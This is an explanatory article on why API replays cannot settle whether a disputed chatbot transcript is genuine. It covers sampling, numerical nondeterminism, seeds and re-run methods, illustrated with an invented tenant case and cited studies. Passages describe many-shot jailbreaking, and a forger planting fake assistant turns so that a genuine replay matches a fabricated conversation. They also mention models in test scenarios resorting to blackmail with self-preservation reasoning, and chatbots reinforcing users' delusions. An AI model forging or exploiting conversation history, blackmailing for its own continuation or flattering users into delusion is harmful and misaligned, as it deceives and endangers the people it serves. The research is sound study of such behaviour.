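# Limits of API replay for reproducing a disputed chatbot conversation

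## What an API replay is and what counts as a match

An API replay is a way to check a disputed chatbot conversation by sending the recorded messages to the model through the provider's application programming interface (API) and seeing whether it answers as it did in the record. Software developers use the API to build a model into their own programs. ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots are apps that companies have built around such models, and most users use only the app. The API is still the obvious place for an outsider to test a claim, because requests through it are cheap and easy to automate.

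In an invented case, a tenant asks a chatbot about a broken boiler. At turn 4 (a turn is one user message and the reply to it), the chatbot recommends withholding rent until the landlord repairs the boiler. The conversation moves on to letters, deadlines and the tenant's budget. When the tenant mentions the advice again at turn 30, the chatbot denies having given it. The tenant publishes a screenshot of the two replies and, when people doubt it, the text of all thirty turns. A sceptic sends the messages through the API, gets a reply that acknowledges the advice, and declares the screenshot a fake. Whether the replay supports that conclusion depends on exactly what the sceptic sent and what would have counted as a match.

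### How a chat model writes a reply

A chat model writes in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model works from its context, which is everything it receives when it writes a reply: instructions, earlier turns, memory, files and search results. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, describes the writing as a loop. The model uses the context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula converts the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the context, and the loop repeats.

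If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities come to about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent, so a decoder that draws at random passes over the favourite more than a third of the time. At 0.5 the favourite rises to 87 percent. At zero the decoder simply takes the top token, although small numerical differences on the provider's servers can still change which token that is.

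Each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next one, so a single different token can change the rest of the reply. If one turn-30 reply opens with "I did" and another with "I never", each will probably continue in a way that fits its opening.

### Why the caller must send the whole conversation

The model keeps nothing between requests. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, which means that the caller sends the full history every time. OpenAI's developer documentation likewise calls each text request "independent and stateless". To get a thirtieth reply, someone replaying the conversation has to send thirty user messages and the twenty-nine replies between them.

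Both companies do offer storage as a convenience. Anthropic has a test version of stored threads, which expire five minutes after the last request, and OpenAI lets a developer chain a new request to an earlier response. OpenAI still bills the whole chain as input, which is consistent with the model rereading everything. These tools don't help the sceptic much, because they continue conversations that a developer began through the API, and the tenant's conversation took place in the app.

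Statelessness makes a transcript harder to authenticate because the model responds to whatever history it is sent, including assistant messages it never wrote. Anthropic tells developers that they can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. A forger could therefore insert a recommendation at turn 4 that no model wrote and still get a genuine reply at turn 30.

The opposite error, a missing turn, is just as easy to make. Researchers often reach models through a gateway, a third-party service that passes requests to many providers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) uses a scripted conversation of 25 turns to test whether such services preserve the full context. If a gateway dropped the early turns of the tenant's conversation, the rent advice would be missing from the model's context. The sceptic's replay might well then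 produce a denial that the model had given any, which would seem to confirm the screenshot.

Even a complete copy of the visible text can omit some of what the model received. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI advises developers to send those reasoning items back, in encrypted form, along with the visible replies. A screenshot contains neither these items nor the system prompt, the instructions that the provider or developer places before the conversation and that the user usually never sees. The sceptic can enter any system prompt in the API or leave it blank, but the app has its own.

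The request must also name a model. A snapshot is one dated version that the provider intends to leave unchanged. An alias is a stable name that the provider can later point to a different snapshot. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared health answers from ChatGPT and the API in *Challenges of Auditing*. They reached one model through the alias gpt-5.3-chat-latest and another as gpt-5.4, at a time when the only snapshot behind that name was gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. A sceptic who copies down an alias has not necessarily identified the model the tenant talked to.

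### Ways to repeat a conversation

A fixed-history replay supplies the recorded turns, including the chatbot's, and asks the model for only the next reply. For the tenant's turn 30, this takes one request. It tests only the denial, because the supplied history already contains the turn-4 recommendation. To test whether the model would recommend withholding rent, the sceptic needs a separate fixed-history replay that stops after the tenant's fourth message.

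A full re-run sends only the user's messages, one at a time, and lets the model write every reply. The re-run can diverge from the original conversation within a few turns, even though this method looks closer to the original event. Suppose the new reply at turn 4 suggests a letter to the landlord and doesn't mention rent. The tenant's fifth message, which asks how to announce the withholding, now responds to advice the chatbot didn't give in the re-run. If the chatbot says at turn 30 that it never recommended withholding rent, that statement would be true, so the re-run would not reproduce the disputed behaviour.

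The sceptic can also retype the tenant's messages into the app. This is also a full re-run, since an ordinary user cannot write the chatbot's side of the conversation, but it includes the app's own instructions and features. Retyping is slow. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), research assistants pasted messages into ChatGPT by hand for twenty turns per conversation, using its temporary-chat mode so that one conversation would not influence the next.

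The choice of history can change the result of a replay. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that gives a pass or fail verdict on the last reply of a long conversation. When the researchers returned a model's own earlier conversation to it and asked only for a new final reply, the verdict flipped in 0.0 percent of cases. When they reused only the user's side and let the same model answer afresh, it flipped in 3.6 percent. They also paired models that had received opposite verdicts on the same scenario. When they gave one model the other's material, its verdict changed to match the other model's in 46 to 63 percent of cases.

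That is encouraging for fixed-history replay, but a pass or fail verdict is much coarser than a particular sentence. Chen and colleagues also knew which model had produced each record, while the sceptic can't be sure. If the tenant was talking to a different model, the replay gives one model another's history, which is the arrangement that often changed the outcome.

Pasting the tenant's thirty messages into a request without the chatbot's replies would delete the recommendation that the chatbot is supposed to have denied. Removing the replies can also change how well a model performs. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), another benchmark of long dialogues, includes a similar condition that keeps the user's turns but removes the assistant's content. On one of the abilities tested, models often did worse than with the full fixed history, apparently because the earlier replies had helped them remember.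 On another, they usually did better than when they had written the history themselves, because their own intermediate replies had carried outdated information forward.

### What counts as a match

The strictest standard is a verbatim match, in which the replay produces the same words as the record. A behavioural match requires only that the model do the same disputed thing, such as denying its earlier advice, in any words. Under a third standard, the sceptic runs the replay many times and checks whether the behaviour occurs at a similar rate. People who argue over a screenshot tend to switch between these standards, even though each tests something different.

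Only a verbatim match provides much evidence that a transcript is authentic. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible twenty-token sequences. Most of those are gibberish that no model would write, so the figure overstates how unlikely a chance match is, but a long reply is still very unlikely to match word for word by coincidence unless it is a stock refusal. A verbatim match links the reply to the model and the supplied history, but it cannot establish that this history ever happened in the app, because a forger with API access could have generated the same reply beforehand.

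A failed verbatim match is much weaker evidence than a successful one, since accurate records will often fail to match too. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often a model gives the same answer when it receives the same prompt twice under the same settings. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1 did so 96.4 percent of the time, GPT-5-mini 75.1 percent and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B 64.8 percent. These figures compare only final answers, not phrasing, so word-for-word agreement can only be rarer. A sceptic can't reasonably expect a replay to match the record more often than the model's own repeated outputs match each other.

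One behavioural match in a faithful replay is enough to show that the model can behave this way, but what else it shows depends on how the match was obtained. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces what in a conversation led to a model's output, uses a protocol that copies the user's turns from the record and regenerates the assistant's. For each ordinary reply, it draws four candidates and keeps the one closest to the record by a similarity measure. This suits its purpose of staying near the original conversation. In a dispute, the best of four attempts would show that the model can produce such a reply, but not whether the reply is typical.

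Similarity is also a poor test for a denial, because "I recommended withholding rent" and "I never recommended withholding rent" differ by only one word. Human judges do better on sentences like these, but they disagree about subtler behaviour. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two graders scored things like flattery and the reinforcement of delusions, and their turn-by-turn scores had a correlation of only 0.41. It would help if the tenant and the sceptic agreed beforehand whether "I may have mentioned it as one option" counts as a denial.

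A single run cannot show how often the model denies the advice. Pu and colleagues put every question to each version of the system three times to see the run-to-run variation, meaning how much answers differ under the same conditions. Three runs would give only a rough idea of the rate of a rare denial. The tenant has only one conversation, which cannot establish a rate either. The sceptic can estimate how often the model denies the advice in the replay, but someone must also repeat the conversation in the app to find out whether the app denies it equally often.

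The hardest question is why the chatbot denied its advice in this conversation. To answer it, the investigator has to start from a faithful replay, change something, and see whether the outcome changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, do this by replacing one of the assistant's turns with the word "Acknowledged", replaying the user's later messages as recorded, and letting the model rewrite its later replies. They applied the method to 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than it did when given the whole task in one message. In 63.7 percent of them, replacing at least one turn improved the final result, although most of the turns they tried made no difference. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) takes a similar approach to mental-health conversations, rewriting a single user or assistant message. In the tenant's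 conversation, a natural turn to change would be a reply in the middle where the chatbot listed the available options and left out rent.

An edited replay of this kind should also be run many times. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that a single sample is inadequate for causal claims about a model's reasoning, and it repeatedly resamples what follows a given point. In test scenarios where models resorted to blackmail, it found that the sentences about self-preservation in their reasoning had little causal effect on the decision, so a motive that appears in a transcript may not explain what the model did.

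### What a perfect replay would hold fixed

A reply can in principle be repeated exactly even though its tokens are chosen at random. Hydari and Iqbal show this with two copies of a model that have the same context and the same stream of random numbers. If the computation is also identical, both copies assign the same probabilities and pick the same first token. Their contexts are then still identical, so they pick the same second token, and so on. A verbatim match is guaranteed only when the model, context, random numbers and computation are all the same, but a behavioural match may still occur when these conditions are not fully met.

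1. Model weights. The replay must use the same learned numbers, and the same tokenizer to cut text into tokens. An outsider can ask for the right snapshot if the provider still offers it, but Anthropic warns that all requests to a retired model fail.
2. Serving software. The programs and hardware that run the model must carry out the arithmetic in the same way. Someone who runs an open model at home can control much of this, and a customer of a commercial API almost none of it.
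3. Settings. These include the temperature, any limit on which tokens the decoder may draw, and the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. The caller can choose many of them, but has to guess what the app used.
4. Random draws. The decoder must receive the same random numbers in the same order. Some APIs accept a seed, a number that starts the random sequence, though providers may promise only their best effort at repeatability. The tenant's screenshot gives no seed in any case.
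5. Full context. The model must receive the same system prompt and every turn in order, together with any memory, files, search results and hidden reasoning that were present the first time. The tenant can publish the visible turns. Pu and colleagues conclude that researchers who use the API cannot fully replicate the rest.

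## Why the same request gives different answers, even at temperature zero

Even with the right model snapshot, the complete history and the app's system prompt, the sceptic may get a reply at turn 30 that differs from the one in the tenant's screenshot. In normal use, the decoder picks tokens at random, and the arithmetic on the provider's servers varies slightly between requests. Setting the temperature to zero stops the random picking but not the variation in the arithmetic.

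### Random choice between tokens

Say the model has begun its turn-30 reply with "I", and only two tokens have a serious chance of coming next: "did", with a score of 2, and "never", with a score of 1. The probability formula, known as softmax, then reduces to

p(did) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 1) / T))

At a temperature of 1, this gives 73 percent for "did" and 27 percent for "never". At 0.5, dividing by T doubles the gap between the scores, and the split becomes 88 to 12. At 2, it is 62 to 38. "Did" remains more likely at every temperature, but the tenant's chance of reading a denial roughly triples as the temperature rises from 0.5 to 2.

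Many systems also trim the list of candidates before the draw. Hydari and Iqbal describe two common methods. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. In the example, at a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps both tokens, but a top-p of 0.7 keeps only "did", so the decoder cannot write "never". A setting that the sceptic can't see could therefore determine whether the disputed reply was possible.

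Random choice also makes verbatim matches very rare. The chance that the decoder writes a particular reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. A reply of 300 tokens is a little over 200 words. If its tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.8 (the value that would give the same product if every token had it), the chance that a second draw repeats the reply is 0.8^300, or about 8 in 10^30. In practice, no number of reruns will produce that match. For much more predictable text, with a mean of 0.99, the chance is still only about 5 percent, and it reaches 74 percent at a mean of 0.999.

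Short replies are another matter, since ten tokens at a mean of 0.8 recur about 11 percent of the time.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a behavioural match, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that deny the advice, whatever their wording. If nearly every reply that begins "I never" is a denial, the chance of a denial in the example stays close to 27 percent however long the reply is.

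### From a rounding error to a different word

A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero in the formula, so software usually treats it as a separate case and picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Hydari and Iqbal explain that if two tokens tie exactly, the software typically takes whichever comes first in the vocabulary. Nothing in this procedure is random, so with exact arithmetic the model would return the same 300 tokens every time.

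Servers store each number with a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a server kept only three significant digits, adding 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right would give 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. Adding the two fours first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Horace He gives a more extreme example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He took eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

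Many engineers think the order of addition changes between identical requests because of how GPUs, the chips that run most large models, divide up their work. According to He, this explanation misses the real cause. The engineers reason that a GPU has many cores calculating at the same time, and if each core adds its result to a shared total when it finishes, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains the variation along these lines, and He quotes its wording as an example.

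His simplest evidence is a test in which he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. Every result was identical to the last bit, even though the numbers had limited precision and many cores were running at once. The order in which cores finish matters only for an operation called an atomic add, in which each core adds to a shared total as it finishes. According to He, language models typically compute their scores without atomic adds, because programmers have efficient ways to combine partial sums in a fixed order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return the same numbers.

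A server processes many people's requests together in a batch because this uses the chip more efficiently. A user controls only their own request, and the batch size depends on how busy the service is. The routines that run on the GPU, called kernels, change their method with the batch size. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's row of numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, that would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each row among several cores and then combines their subtotals. This changes where rounding happens, which can change the result. Horace He demonstrated this by multiplying one row of a matrix on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed, although mathematically the other rows don't affect it.

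A system is batch-invariant if a request gets the same numerical result regardless of which other requests the server processes with it. Most systems are not, and Horace He considers this the main reason nearly all commercial endpoints give varying answers at temperature zero. The variation depends on how many requests are processed together, not on what other users wrote. The same problem occurs on chips other than GPUs.

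A replay may add variation of its own. During the tenant's conversation, the server may have cached its calculations for the earlier turns and processed only the newest message, whereas the sceptic's request sends all thirty turns at once. He points out that attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, can add numbers in a different order depending on how much of the text is already cached. The sceptic's numbers could therefore differ from the tenant's in their last digits, even on an idle server.

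Such differences usually have no visible effect because the most likely token stays the same, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that lists sugar, flour and a third ingredient. If "eggs" has a probability of 50.0 percent and "butter" 49.9 percent, a tiny error reverses their order, and greedy decoding produces a different recipe.

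Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a model answering a question gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another answer to the same question, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65 percent to 46.64. The model was using BF16, a common 16-bit number format that saves memory by keeping few digits. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent numbers only in steps of 0.125. The gap between the two words' scores, from which the model computes the probabilities, had changed by about 0.125. If the scores were in that range, a single rounding step was enough to erase a lead of almost six percentage points and change which word ranked first.

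After a near-tie flips to a different token, the rest of the reply can diverge even if no other near-tie occurs. In a full re-run, the difference carries over into later turns.

### Where a reply is fragile

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities instead of looking for changes in the text. They ran four open models of roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of chip, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei. Each test question shared a batch with one to fifteen others, and they repeated every setting 50 times. They compared only the tokens before the outputs first diverged, so that every run had the same context.

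Over the 50 runs, the probability varied by less than 0.01 percent for about 90 percent of the leading candidate tokens. The variation reached 5 percent for roughly 1 percent of them. The low typical figure is a little misleading because most of these candidates had almost no chance of being selected, so their probabilities could vary only slightly. The variation was substantial only for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. It was similar on all four chips, and it hardly changed between 270 million and 12 billion parameters in a separate test on one family of models.

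The scores shifted by similar amounts everywhere, but softmax converts similar score shifts into different changes in probability, which explains the pattern. A small shift δ in a token's score changes its probability p by roughly p(1 − p)δ / T, where T is the temperature. At T = 1, a shift of 0.125 changes a probability of 0.5 by about 3 percentage points and a probability of 0.99 by about 0.1 points.

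Fu and colleagues propose that the token probabilities from a single run may show how sensitive a reply is to numerical variation, which could reduce the need for reruns in a dispute. Where an API returns those probabilities, the sceptic can check them at the word where an acknowledgement and a denial first differ. In the two-token example, the scores of "did" and "never" differ by 1, which is eight times the rounding step in the "know" and "have" case, so noise the size of that step would not change the choice at temperature zero. If the model reasons before it answers, though, the replies may have diverged thousands of tokens earlier, in text that neither the tenant nor the sceptic can see.

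### A thousand runs of one prompt

He also tested how often whole replies differ. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one occurred 78 times.

All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 runs also diverged from one another later. When He switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. This strongly supports his explanation, because he kept the model, prompt and temperature the same and changed only how the server did its arithmetic.

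No version accounted for more than 7.8 percent of the runs, so two runs picked at random at temperature zero would match in full at most about 8 times in 100. That is far better than the odds under random sampling, but a sceptic who treated a mismatch as proof of forgery would still reject a genuine transcript more than nine times out of ten. A reply of 100 tokens would have matched every time, and the first difference between the longer replies was harmless, since Queens is part of New York City. These results come from one prompt on one model, though, and a reply with a near-tie between tokens in its first sentence could diverge much earlier.

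Batch invariance slows the model down. On a single GPU, He timed a smaller Qwen model generating 1,000 replies of around 100 tokens each. The standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, took 26 seconds. His first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with an improved attention kernel took 42, about 60 percent longer than the standard version. He attributes much of the slowdown to software that was not yet optimised. Joshi and colleagues report that later deterministic modes in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, have reduced the slowdown but are still noticeably slower.

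A provider that accepted this trade-off would make its own replays much more reliable. The tenant and the sceptic would benefit only if the app had been running this way during the conversation, with the same model and software, and someone had recorded the settings.

### Hardware, precision and long reasoning

Whereas He changed only the kernels, Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware and batch size, which is closer to what happens when a request goes to a different data centre. They ran four open models at temperature zero in twelve set-ups, using two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated the tests in three number formats: BF16, the slightly more precise FP16, and the 32-bit FP32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, and two were ordinary chat models.

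The table gives the results on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Each figure is a standard deviation across the twelve set-ups, so zero would mean the hardware and batch size made no difference.

| Model | Type | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Answer length, BF16 (tokens) | Answer length, FP16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 9.15 | 5.74 | 9,190 | 5,990 |
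| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | reasoning | 4.60 | 6.00 | 9,349 | 7,822 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | chat | 1.71 | 0 | 211 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | chat | 1.92 | 1.30 | 119 | 50 |

Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the largest accuracy figure corresponds to nearly three problems. That is a large effect from changing the hardware and batch size, given that the model and questions stayed the same and there was no random sampling. The differences in length partly reflect the design, since the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the chat models only 2,048. But length also contributes to the variation, because every additional token is another opportunity for a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two candidates in reasoning models are often very close in probability.

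FP32 removed almost all of the variation, and what remained on AIME'24 was negligible. On MATH500, another set of mathematics problems, more than 90 percent of the first model's answers diverged at some point under BF16, compared with 2.2 percent under FP32. FP32 takes twice the memory and running time of BF16, which makes it unattractive for a commercial service. As a compromise, the researchers built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It kept divergence below 3.4 percent and used 34 percent less memory than full FP32.

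He's criticism of their explanation does not undermine these measurements, because changing the hardware or the batch size alters the order of addition whether or not the cores race one another.

The evidence on the effect of batch size conflicts. Yuan and colleagues saw token probabilities vary more in small batches, while Fu and colleagues saw them vary more in large ones. But Yuan and colleagues split each model over two or four GPUs, whereas Fu and colleagues used one GPU and ran each question alongside randomly chosen others. An outsider can't infer from either study whether a commercial service is more consistent when it is busy or quiet.

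### Seeds and the settings that APIs still accept

A seed makes the random draws repeatable, but the reply can still change. In the simplest method, the decoder lays the token probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a number in that range, and picks the token whose interval contains it. In the example at temperature 1, "did" runs from 0 to 0.731 and "never" covers the rest. A draw of 0.730 gives "did", but if a rounding difference moves the boundary to 0.729, the same draw gives "never". Rounding differences can therefore change the reply to a seeded request, just as they can at temperature zero.

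A seed's effect also depends on the software that uses it. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that some programs use the method just described, while vLLM adds seeded random noise to every candidate's score and picks the highest total. Both methods choose each token with the right probability, but they can pick different words from the same seed.

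The same researchers tested seeds on a commercial service by sending one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. They merged the replies into a tree, where each node is a beginning shared by one or more replies. About 95 percent of the nodes had a single continuation, 5 percent had two, and 0.2 percent had more. In a similar test with Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, 99.8 percent of the nodes had a single continuation.

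These percentages count points in the tree, so they do not mean that 95 percent of replies matched. They also make the service look more consistent than it was, because a fork can't appear after a beginning that only one reply reached. Rinberg and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two tests to load and to how the service spreads work across machines. That fits He's account, but the tests also used different models, and the researchers do not give the temperature.

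OpenAI has never promised more than approximate repeatability. In June 2026, *Advanced usage*, its guide for developers, still described the seed parameter as a way to get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. Each response comes with a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the combination of model weights, infrastructure and configuration used to produce it. OpenAI warns that replies can occasionally differ even when the seed, the other parameters and the fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which offers a seed on the same best-effort terms, adds that requests with a higher limit on reply length generally give less repeatable results, as one would expect if each extra token is another chance to diverge.

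The seed parameter may not remain available. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer writes that the company has already marked it as deprecated in Chat Completions, one of its two main text interfaces. Another participant recommends setting top-p to one in a million instead, which leaves only the most likely token and so amounts to greedy decoding. According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for that interface, the supported parameters vary by model.

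Anthropic has gone further in removing these controls. Developers could set either temperature or top-p for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. OpenRouter, a gateway service, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7 (*Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*) and Claude 5 Sonnet (*Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*). Developers also can no longer set a fixed token budget for Claude 5 Sonnet's reasoning.

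Services differ in how they handle a request that still includes a temperature. OpenRouter ignores the setting. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the request can fail, according to a user's report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. Cursor's reply confirmed that Opus 4.7 no longer accepts a temperature. If a gateway discards the setting without returning an error, a sceptic may unknowingly publish a "temperature zero" replay that was really an ordinary random draw.

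### The model's favourite and the tenant's draw

If the sceptic's API does honour a temperature of zero, the replay in the two-token example returns "I did" every time. But if the app sampled at a temperature of 1, 27 percent of users in the tenant's position would have read "I never". At 0.5, 12 percent would have. The tenant's reply was probably sampled this way, at a temperature and top-p that the app does not disclose.

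A greedy replay takes the most probable token at each step, but the resulting reply may not be the most probable one overall. For example, if "Yes" has a 60 percent chance of opening the answer and its most likely continuation has a 50 percent chance, the full reply has a probability of 30 percent. If "No" has a 40 percent chance of opening the answer and its most likely continuation has a 90 percent chance, that reply has a probability of 36 percent. Greedy decoding picks "Yes" as the first token, so it never reaches the more probable reply.

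Joshi and colleagues make a broader case against relying on single deterministic runs, which in their tests underestimated the risk of rare but dangerous outputs. Those outputs appeared only when they sampled repeatedly and varied the prompts. They treat this as an argument against deterministic serving in general, which goes too far, since a server with batch-invariant kernels can still sample at random and record the seed. But their evidence does count against a sceptic who runs the model once at temperature zero and calls the screenshot a fake, because a denial of earlier advice may well be one of those rare outputs.

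The test is more informative when it supports the tenant's account. If a fixed-history replay at temperature zero denies the advice, the denial doesn't depend on an unlikely sample, because the model's top choice at every step led to it. If the replay acknowledges the advice, the model may still answer differently at ordinary settings, so the sceptic should sample at those settings enough times to estimate how often it does.

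## Replaying a long conversation turn by turn

Even to sample turn 30 many times at the right settings, the sceptic needs the twenty-nine earlier replies as input. The model can generate them again, but each new reply could take the conversation in a different direction. Copying them from the record avoids this, but the disputed text then influences the result.

### How a full re-run leaves its course

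Suppose that at each turn of a full re-run, the model has a 90 percent chance of writing a reply that the tenant's next recorded message still fits. The chance that the conversation is still on course falls below half after 7 turns and to about 12 percent (0.9^20) after 20. Only about 5 percent of re-runs would still be on course when the tenant asks the disputed question at turn 30. For an even chance of getting that far, the model would need a 97.6 percent chance of staying on course at each turn.

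The 90 percent is an assumption, and the calculation treats every departure as permanent. In real conversations, the user's messages vary in how much they depend on the chatbot's replies. If the tenant writes "How do I tell my landlord I'm withholding rent?", the conversation returns to rent whatever the last reply was about. "The second one, please" is much worse for a re-run, because it selects the second item of whatever list the model has just written, and the conversation continues with no sign that anything has gone wrong.

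Hydari and Iqbal describe an AI agent as a loop in which each output leads to an observation that shapes the next output. In a chat, the observation is the user's next message, which a full re-run fixes in advance. Even at a temperature of zero, rounding differences can cause the model's replies to drift from the original conversation.

Some drift is harmless, and in the TurnFlow benchmark, fresh replies from the same model rarely changed the final verdict. But a full re-run is most useful near the start of a conversation. Under the same 90 percent assumption, 73 percent of re-runs would still be on course when the tenant sends the fourth message, so the sceptic could reasonably use re-runs to test whether the model recommends withholding rent.

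### Letting another model play the user

A simulated user is a second language model that reads each new reply and writes a message to fit it. The conversation makes sense from beginning to end because both sides adapt to each other, as they did in the original. Kirgis and colleagues used a simulated user in their audit of ChatGPT.

This kind of replay substitutes a simulated user for the tenant, whose behaviour may be part of the dispute. For instance, the tenant may have badgered the chatbot into the denial by asking the same question in five different ways. Someone has to write the simulated user's instructions, and "be persistent" or "be polite" settles that matter in advance. Instructions based on either the tenant's or the sceptic's account will probably favour the person who gave it.

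A language model may also play the user poorly. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, consider it unclear whether a model can reproduce a user in crisis or stay coherent over a very long exchange, so they had a researcher play the user. A simulated user is better suited to a more general question, such as how often a model denies its own advice when tenants of a certain kind ask about it.

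### Why a fixed history can produce its own match

In a fixed-history replay, each recorded user message fits the reply before it. But the model treats the chatbot's recorded replies as its own, whoever wrote them, and tends to continue in the same manner.

Attackers already exploit this tendency. In many-shot jailbreaking, they fill the context with examples of a model doing something it should refuse, and the more examples there are, the more likely the model is to do the same. A forger could use this method with fewer examples. Two invented denials at turns 12 and 21 would probably make a real denial at turn 30 more likely. If the model produced that denial, the sceptic's replay would match a conversation that never took place.

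The study by Nicholls and colleagues is the closest published equivalent to the sceptic's test. In September 2025 a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant in the ordinary ChatGPT app. Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot took the name "Anima", claimed to be conscious and helped him document the evidence. In December the researchers used an API to test five models that had not written the conversation. They sent each model a test message, such as a question about stopping psychiatric medication, either with no history or after the first 50 or all 116 turns. Human raters gave each reply two scores from 0 to 3, one for risky behaviour and one for safe behaviour.

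GPT-4o almost completely adopted the manner of the conversation it inherited. Its average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. It denied being conscious when it had no history, but described itself as an emergent mind when given the full history. Someone who saw only that last reply could easily take it as confirmation that GPT-4o had written the whole transcript. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose similarly, from 0.90 to 2.08, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored high even with no history.

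Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, by contrast, mostly departed from the pattern of the earlier replies. When GPT-5.2 was given the first 50 turns, its risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 and its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. Both models apologised for having encouraged Lee earlier, although other software had written those replies. An apology or acknowledgement in the sceptic's replay is therefore no evidence that the model gave the advice.

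GPT-5.2's result also shows that replay can fail to reproduce a genuine conversation. The Lee conversation did take place in ChatGPT, but three months later a newer model from the same company rejected the replies attributed to it. A sceptic with access only to the newer model might have concluded that no OpenAI model could have written them.

The scores for single replies should be treated with some caution because the researchers generated only one reply for most combinations of model, history and test message, at a temperature of 1. They repeated two combinations five more times. Grok, answering a message that hinted at suicide, encouraged the user in four of the five repeats and hedged in the other. Claude took the same position in all six of its replies, but this is weak evidence of consistency, since a model that took a different position a third of the time would still give six matching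 replies about 9 percent of the time. The test messages were also new, so there were no original replies to compare with the generated ones.

### The Brooks transcript

The New York Times tried something similar with a real user's conversation. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He later gave the newspaper the complete record of more than 5,000 exchanges. In its article, which DT Next republished as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, the newspaper asks whether other companies' chatbots would have behaved better.

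The reporters sent excerpts of both sides of the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through their APIs. Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages and ended with a message from Brooks. The model wrote only the next reply. Both models answered much as ChatGPT had, no matter which part of the conversation the excerpt came from. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and had not eaten that day, all three confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

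Brooks escaped the delusion with Gemini's help. When he described the discovery in a new conversation, Gemini put the chance of the story being true at close to zero. The reporters plausibly attribute the difference to the lack of build-up, but Brooks also asked a different question from the ones in the excerpts and may have used a different version of Gemini. Nicholls and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because they kept the final message the same and changed only the history.

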